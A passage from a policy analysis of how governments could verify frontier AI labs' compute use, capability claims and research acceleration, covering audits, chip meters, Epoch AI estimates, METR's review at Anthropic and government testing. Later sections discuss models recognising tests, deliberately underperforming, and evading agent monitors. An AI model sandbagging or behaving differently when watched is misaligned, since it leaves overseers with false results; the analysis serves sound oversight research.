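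Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade it. That figure is a forecast, and the audit system has not yet been proven in practice. In their announcement, they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

An error of 6% wouldn't prevent a government from distinguishing a lab that spends 20% of its compute on capabilities research from one that spends 64%, but it would be serious when enforcing a cap. Dean and Larsen discuss capping capabilities research at 15% of a lab's compute from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI itself) by a year. If the 6% applies to all of a lab's compute, a lab that reported 15% might be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows.

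The AI Futures Project has suggested discouraging mislabelling by requiring labs to publish the code and results from the compute they set aside for safety research, with limited exceptions. A lab that used this compute for capabilities research would fund the work alone and share the results with its competitors. The requirement might start at 5% of a lab's compute, which is small enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capabilities. However, a lab might keep its best code out of safety research for fear of leaks, which would make the research less useful.

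### Correct declarations and complete ones

Even an accurate log may be incomplete, so *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) separates checking that the compute the auditor can see follows the declared split from checking that the lab has no other compute.

According to Baker and colleagues, to show that a declaration is correct, inspectors must confirm that the lab produced its models and their outputs as it claims, and that the models have the properties the rules require. To show that it is complete, they must confirm that the lab has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

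An inspector could test whether a declared training run was real by repeating a small part of it. The lab would hand over the code, the data, and copies of the model saved before and after that part, and the inspector would check whether the repeat gave the same result. This requires a computer that both sides trust. It also requires better ways to spot code or data designed to fool the test, which Baker and colleagues list as another unsolved problem.

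When a lab serves customers, the inspector needs to know which model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype, built by Anthropic and several partners, that produces a mathematical proof of this. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. But generating it takes about 72 times as much GPU capacity as producing the reply normally, and up to 94 times under heavy load. A lab that wanted to limit the extra GPU use to 1% could prove only about one reply in 7,200. That might be enough if the inspector chose the replies afterwards, but it would not verify anything about the lab's training runs.

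*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for the operator of a known cluster to prove that no undeclared work ran on it. The auditor would check that the operator could not have tampered with the evidence and that the operator's claims are consistent with each other. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would cover only the clusters the auditor knew about.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to get this evidence. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power and similar signals. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each could in principle verify compliance by itself if states developed it fully. For now, though, determined cheats could probably get around the three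 hardware methods. The other three need much less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

This research mostly concerns states that would try hard to deceive each other. An American official checking an American company has an easier task. The company's staff can quit and talk, its landlords keep their own records, and its executives can go to prison for lying to the government. A method that a hostile state could defeat might still be good enough for a domestic regulator.

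### Which checks are ready

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by whether they monitor chips, verify claims or enforce rules, and rates their readiness from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most, such as meters inside the chips and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. The table covers five of these monitoring methods.

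| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip-hours, chip types and network use for each customer | Ready now | Covers one provider at a time |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Ready now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how active a site is | Ready now for coarse detection | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
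| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Needs some engineering | Customers can spread work across providers |
| Meters inside the chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs years of research | No working prototype |

Billing records are the most useful of these for checking OpenAI and Anthropic, because the two labs rent almost all their chips. Cloud companies have commercial reasons to count chip-hours accurately, and they can report the count without looking at a lab's code. An official with the bills from every provider could compare them with the total the lab declared. Billing records are less useful for checking Google DeepMind, because the lab and its main provider belong to the same company.

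Customers could also split a large job into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud providers could probably detect this with the information they can realistically collect.

Workload classification uses machine learning to recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95% across ten model designs, but most alarms can still be false if few jobs are AI training. If 100 of 10,000 jobs at a cloud provider are AI training and the classifier is right about 95% of jobs of each kind, it correctly flags 95 jobs and wrongly flags 495, so about five out of six alarms are false. At a frontier lab, almost every job involves AI, so an official needs to know whether a job is training a new model or serving customers, and which model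 it involves.

Electricity meters already measure how much power a data centre uses, and a lab would find it hard to pass off thousands of busy chips as idle. But a whole-building meter cannot distinguish one kind of heavy computing from another. When Ansari wrote in April, no published study had measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

A recent experiment suggests that finer measurements can do much better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU while it was idle, answering requests or training. The sensor was a loop of wire that detects current from outside. Kimpson taught a monitor to recognize only idling and answering requests, so that it would flag anything else. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches in which the GPU was secretly training,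 even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise the training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which the GPU alternated between training and permitted work, typically within three seconds.

The method is not yet ready for use in a data centre. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 GPUs each had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is very weak evidence for the true rate. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson tested a rule that banned all training, but a frontier lab trains constantly and legitimately. An inspector would need to tell declared training runs from undeclared ones, which is harder.

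A meter inside each chip would be the most direct check on the number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a report on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, suggests such features could support reports of how much compute a lab used while protecting its secrets. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia meant them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's internal software. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against anyone determined to cheat. One proposed replacement would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip and use less than 1% of its transistors.

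Ansari cites estimates that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chipmakers started today, metering would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. Ansari also worries that the opportunity may not last, because governments can require meters most easily while only a few companies make advanced chips.

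Some researchers are therefore trying to adapt existing data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that operators could add to them quickly. But the technical tools for verifying an agreement between countries were not ready to deploy as of 1 December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert. A treaty signed today to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

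### Estimating a lab's compute from outside

Officials can also compare a lab's reported compute with an outside estimate based on public evidence, such as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

The calculation starts with the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia sold, after a delay of up to six months for installation. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment uses about 1,450 watts. A GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, uses about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much computing. Epoch AI divides the power among the chips on this basis and gets the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. It allows for rounding in OpenAI's figure and for a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads.

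This estimate depends on OpenAI's own figure, so it is not an independent check. Epoch AI therefore tried a second method, starting from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. It estimated the rate of spending at the end of the year and divided that by typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million, with a 90% interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods agree closely for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the spending method gave 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method.

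The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI's memo to its investors puts Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. The gap could exist because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them. Amazon's sites offer a partial check, since two campuses it appears to have built for Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic rents many other chips, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

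Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, so Epoch AI has to estimate its share of the company's chips. It estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that 69% of them were running, and that DeepMind used 46% of those, or 1.58 million. The 46% figure involves a lot of guesswork and could be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
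|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A rival's estimate and Amazon's sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
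| xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | SpaceX's statements and two known sites |

The estimate for xAI is the most precise because most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis and nobody else was using them. Meta's is the least precise, because the company runs its advertising and recommendation systems on the same kinds of chips as its frontier models.

These intervals are wide enough to hide substantial misreporting. If OpenAI had told a government that it had 1.3 million or 2.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's work would not have contradicted either figure. A report of 800,000 or 3 million would have given officials good reason to ask questions. Outside estimates can therefore expose a grossly false figure, but they can't confirm that a plausible one is right.

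The same uncertainty affects estimates of a lab's share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at around 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some were still in transit or awaiting installation. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's chips made up 11% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the same chips made up 14%.

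Epoch AI also counts a chip as "used" if it is available to the lab, and does not estimate how much the lab runs it. Its figures therefore describe a lab's computing capacity, and would be the same even if many of the chips sat idle.

### What satellite images and sales records can show

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide from above. Satellite images can show when a building goes up, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared site. Images also help establish when a site's chips started running. SpaceX's public statements did not establish when the second group of 110,000 GPUs at its Colossus 2 site started running, but Epoch AI's satellite-based model suggested that only the first group was running in January 2026.

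Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six methods and consider them less robust than any of the six. A picture of a data centre does not show which company is renting the chips inside. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1 from another frontier lab, a change of control that satellite images would not show. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had five months earlier.

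Sales records would not show this either, because SpaceX still owned the chips. They are good evidence of how much computing power exists, because Nvidia and other chipmakers report their revenue to investors, and that puts an upper limit on what all the labs together could be using. They are less reliable for showing how much of it is running, because installation can lag delivery. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months after the cloud companies had received the servers.

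Rented chips make foreign labs' compute especially hard to estimate. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that China rented more than a third of its AI compute abroad. By November a new model had lowered the estimate to about a fifth, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Records of chips shipped to China would not have included this compute. A US rule that took effect on 19 November may give officials better information. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, and it treats data centres whose operators will not answer questions about their customers as potential violators.

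### What officials can check today

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, lists both the amount and the allocation of compute as things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. The evidence is much stronger for the amount. An official can estimate OpenAI's total capacity to within roughly 30% from public information alone, and bills from its cloud providers would probably make the estimate much more accurate. Governments do not need new technology for this, although they may need legal power to demand the bills.

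The compute reported for a single training run is harder to check. Cloud records can show that a lab used 20,000 chips for 90 days, which sets an upper limit on how much training it could have done on them. To confirm that those chips trained the declared model, an inspector would need the lab's internal records or a way to repeat part of the run.

Nobody can yet confirm from outside a lab how it divides its chips among customers, experiments and the next model. An auditor with access to the lab's job records could check the division today, but nobody has measured how large the error would be if the lab tried to mislead the auditor. Officials cannot reliably prove that a lab has no undeclared runs, and the best evidence for now would probably come from employees.

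*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verifying only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and serving customers, would not be enough to stop covert development. Two labs with the same total compute could have used their chips quite differently over the past three months, one to answer customers' questions and the other to train a successor to its best model.

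## Whether reported capabilities can be checked

A lab can prove that a model can do something by producing the result. If it claims that a model found a flaw in a program, for example, an expert can examine the flaw. Most reassuring statements about AI risk are claims that models can't do something. These are much harder to check, because the lab may have tested the model badly or may have a better one that it hasn't mentioned.

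In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR examined the company's internal evidence on this from 12 August to 29 October. Its review is the best test so far of how much an outsider can confirm.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with staff. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It included:

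- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks, graded answers and the amount that AI agents spent on those tasks
- figures for training compute and for gains in efficiency
- headcount, and records of which staff contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, counts of code written and spending on AI agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR believed the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics for the same reason.

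However, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It therefore checked Anthropic's scores and analysis without testing the models itself. The sample tasks and graded answers could have exposed a crude scoring error, but a consistent bias would be harder to spot. For example, if Anthropic had tested its older models less thoroughly than its new ones, recent progress would look faster than it was.

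For its Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR tested internal models directly, and the four companies involved let it read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control. Direct tests measure what a model can do at one moment. To measure the pace of progress, an evaluator also needs comparable scores for older models, and METR relied on Anthropic for those.

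### How firm the estimate is

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the estimate of a doubled pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as the view of most, but not all, of the team. Much of the evidence is secret, but outsiders can examine the part that uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

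METR dated each model from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, so models that the company never released could go on the same timeline as the others. It then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 would mean, for example, a rise of 10 points a year before the date and 19 points a year after it.

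The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

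Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If 5 of the 19 points in the example came from such a jump, the remaining 14 points a year would be 1.4 times the old rate, which is Ord's figure. When making forecasts, a government should expect a faster trend to continue but should not expect a one-off jump to recur.

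Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but only people who have seen that evidence can judge.

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is even less certain. If Anthropic's pace doubled, an 80% share would mean that it would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

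### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

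McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat carried. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other labs how to go faster and so worsen the risks METR worries about. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible and would justify the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how many Anthropic would have made for safety alone.

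METR wrote that readers of its report have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Infobae notes that METR acknowledges the report is not transparent about the evidence. Much of the evidence withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently, which is a good reason to let more of them see it.

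If the public has to trust METR, its independence matters. METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Deliberate deception would be a bigger problem. Anthropic shared drafts of its risk report, with and without redactions, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. A year later, METR had far more access, but it still worked mainly from records that Anthropic had chosen to provide.

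This secrecy doesn't have to apply to governments. Officials with suitable clearances could read the full 100-page report without showing it to rival labs. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it, along with whatever else Anthropic knows. That would let officials check METR's reasoning, but they would still be relying on Anthropic's data.

### What Anthropic had reported

The table compares some of Anthropic's statements in 2026 with what METR found.

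| Anthropic's statement | Date | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from automated research is very low | February | Agreed, but the evidence was inadequate |
| AI has sped up research by less than a factor of 2 | August | Understated; one indicator implied 1.97 |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | September | Staff said AI mainly assists people |
| About 6% of AI research compute goes to safety | September | None, because Anthropic dropped the check |
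| Progress on AECI is 1.7 times as fast as before | By early November | 1.9 times, counting newer unreleased models |

The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR criticized its survey for having a small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, one such error would change the result by five percentage points. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

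Outside testing supported a conclusion about Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own report had failed to establish. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, after the model's release, its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

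In August the problem was how Anthropic worded its estimate. Its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. In its public report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was only just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

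METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was correct, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative. METR's 95% interval on AECI is 1.3 wide, more than 40 times the gap between 1.97 and 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

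An official can avoid this problem by asking for the estimate and its range instead of whether the lab has crossed a threshold. A lab can have reasons both to understate and to overstate its progress. Crossing Anthropic's threshold would require costly security work, which is a reason to report slow progress, but the company was also preparing to sell shares, and investors might reward fast progress.

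How thoroughly METR could check a claim depended on the terms of each review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's argument can find gaps in the reasoning but will usually miss evidence the company left out.

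### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain in Slack polls in October, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the answers little weight.

The polls need not contradict METR's finding that progress had only doubled. Suppose that, before AI, people's own work took up 55% of the time needed to produce a better model, and waiting for experiments and training runs took up the other 45%. If AI made the people 12 times as fast and left the waiting unchanged, the overall speed-up would be:

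1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.0

The 55% is invented, but the calculation shows why an enormous gain for each person can become a modest one for the company. Some of the extra work may also be worth little, since quick experiments can still fail to produce anything useful. One researcher told METR that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so people never ran some experiments, and that they now try far more.

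METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers in early 2026 about how they use AI at work. A sample that large reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't correct the results if people misjudge their own speed, and METR's earlier research found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions about this.

Counting output is a way to measure productivity without asking for opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate the gain in a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, so that gain must be smaller than eightfold. But if each line of code is as useful and as concise as before, the gain from coding agents alone is more than twofold in every standard economic model Kwa tried. Others at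 METR disagree. AI may write longer code for the same job, in which case the assumption fails and the gain is smaller.

### The automation and safety figures

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The page covers the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic wants independent evaluators to monitor these measures in future.

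Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

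Anthropic based its claim that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI R&D work on internal records, including Slack messages. An outsider would need the same records to repeat the measurement, and two people could disagree about whether Claude had led a piece of work or just done a lot of it. Anthropic warns that labs have no standard method for these measurements and that using AI to rate AI's own work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise since February is better evidence than the 26% itself, if Anthropic measured both months the same way.

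The oversight figures are precise but hard to interpret. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. That rate could be low because the agents rarely misbehaved or because the monitor missed most misbehavior. An evaluator could find out which by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

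The compute figures cover one week, from 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. News accounts disagree about a second figure, 12%. Mint and Business Today give it as the share for AI-driven research and development, meaning research that AI carries out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources, depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and a share of research compute is not a share of all the company's compute. A government would have to define what counts as safety work and which compute the share is measured against before comparing labs.

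Anthropic described its figures as conservative and pointed out that some safety research needs people more than chips. METR had planned to check how the company split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The 6% figure is therefore still self-reported, even though METR spent eleven weeks at the company.

### Why released models mislead

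Officials could try to avoid relying on the labs' internal figures by testing the models that the public can use. Epoch AI does this independently and publishes the results. Its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But reasoning models drove that acceleration, and labs had introduced them about a year before the change that METR found at Anthropic. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no new speed-up.

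Anthropic's internal models showed a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The scores of the newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend. An official who relied on released models would have concluded in the summer that progress was continuing as before, and would have noticed the change months late.

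A lab can widen this gap without misleading anyone if it waits longer before releasing a model, which it may do to make the model safer. Outsiders can't distinguish a lab that is holding back a strong model from one that has run out of ideas.

A benchmark can no longer show which of two models is better once both score close to 100%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure,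 even in public models.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the labs. Anthropic controls such evidence, so the argument serves its interests, but METR's experience supports it.

### What government testers add

CAISI tests labs' models itself, so officials don't have to trust a lab's scores. It had run more than 40 tests by May 2026, about two a month since the first labs agreed to take part. It can also check for things that private evaluators can't, such as whether a model could help with an attack that only people with security clearances know how to carry out.

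The lab still chooses which model CAISI tests. It could send a copy from before the final weeks of reinforcement learning, or one without the tools that its own staff use, and CAISI would get accurate results for the wrong version. This could happen without bad intent, since labs update their models constantly and have to pick one version to send. CAISI could ask the lab to keep an exact copy of the model it tested, then compare that copy with the version that staff or customers later use. Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer, like those in Anthropic's FlashProve prototype, could eventually make this comparison more reliable.

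Testers also need enough compute, because AISI's findings imply that a test run with little compute can make a model look weaker than it is inside the lab. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that labs run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, testing a single agent for a few hours would reveal little about what 30,000 of them could do together. CAISI could ask to run its tests on the lab's computers, but the lab might then learn what CAISI was testing for.

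Access may be a bigger obstacle than staff numbers. CAISI's agreements already give it models to test, but no comparable right to the score histories, training records and interviews that METR relied on for its assessment. That assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If CAISI assessed five labs on the same scale every three months, it would need about 550 person-weeks a year, or 12 full-time people, a small fraction of the 184 staff that IFP has suggested for it. Finding 12 people with the right skills would be difficult, since the labs want to hire them too, and each assessment would take up a lot of time from a lab's own experts.

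### When a model recognises the test

A lab can report every result honestly and still be wrong, because models do not always behave in tests as they do in real use. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. It may also underperform, either deliberately or because the testers failed to bring out what it can do.

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but deliberately fails a fifth of those, so it scores 48. If the lab's previous model scored 50, the lab would report in good faith that it had made no progress. The government would receive a correct score and draw a false conclusion from it. Penalties for lying would not prevent this, because the lab would believe its own report.

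Whether a model recognizes a test matters most when testers want to know how it will behave, for example whether it would disable a monitor to finish a task. A good result is weak evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Capability tests are somewhat more reliable because a model can't fake an ability it lacks, although it may cheat by finding the answers or exploiting a flaw in the grading. So a high score that testers have checked for cheating shows the least a model can do, but a low score may understate its ability.

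Testers can read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, or train it further on similar tasks to see whether its score suddenly rises. They can also have a second model monitor the first. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed an agent's actions to detect whether the agent was pursuing another task alongside its assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. This could be a problem for a government testing a lab's best unreleased model, because the only monitor of similar strength may be another copy of that model.

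### A secret discovery that governments could confirm

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

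Readers of the statement cannot check any of this, but Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a US briefing that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Governments had begun to act before the companies' announcement. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

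A lab's claim that its model has found a weakness in a widely used algorithm is unusually easy to confirm. Finding such a weakness is extremely hard, but a specialist can then check it by following the mathematics or trying the attack on a small example, without needing the model or the lab's records or having to trust the lab. A government could confirm a newly found software flaw in much the same way.

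The confirmation established that the discovery was real, but not how much compute the models used, how much people helped them, or what other weaknesses they might find. To learn those things, officials need the labs' records or access to the models. A claim about the pace of research is even harder to confirm, because a lab has no single result to give a specialist to check.

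## Whether accurate figures would show which lab is ahead

Even if every lab reported its figures truthfully and completely, an official could rank the labs in one order by training compute, another by how well their models predict text, and a third by test scores. Each figure describes a different part of a lab's work, and training compute has become a much worse guide to strength since governments began writing laws based on it.

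### Training compute

Compute thresholds made sense when labs improved their models mainly by pretraining them with more compute. That took scarce chips and a lot of energy, which outsiders could track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could also roughly predict a model's capabilities from the resources that went into it, and prepare before it existed.

Anthropic's disclosures of 4 December 2026 undermine this reasoning. Anthropic said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and these include some that advanced the frontier. The figure also counts reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses for training.

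The word "most" allows exceptions, so outsiders' guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, could still be right. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who replied to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable using more than 10^26 FLOP while several of the smaller Opus models used less.

Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, which he believes has contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research.

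Lower training compute can be a sign of strength. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he hasn't seen their data. If he is right, a ranking by training compute would put Anthropic below a less efficient lab with an equally good model. Such a ranking can also misorder models from the same company. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that GPT-5 used less than the older and weaker GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop.

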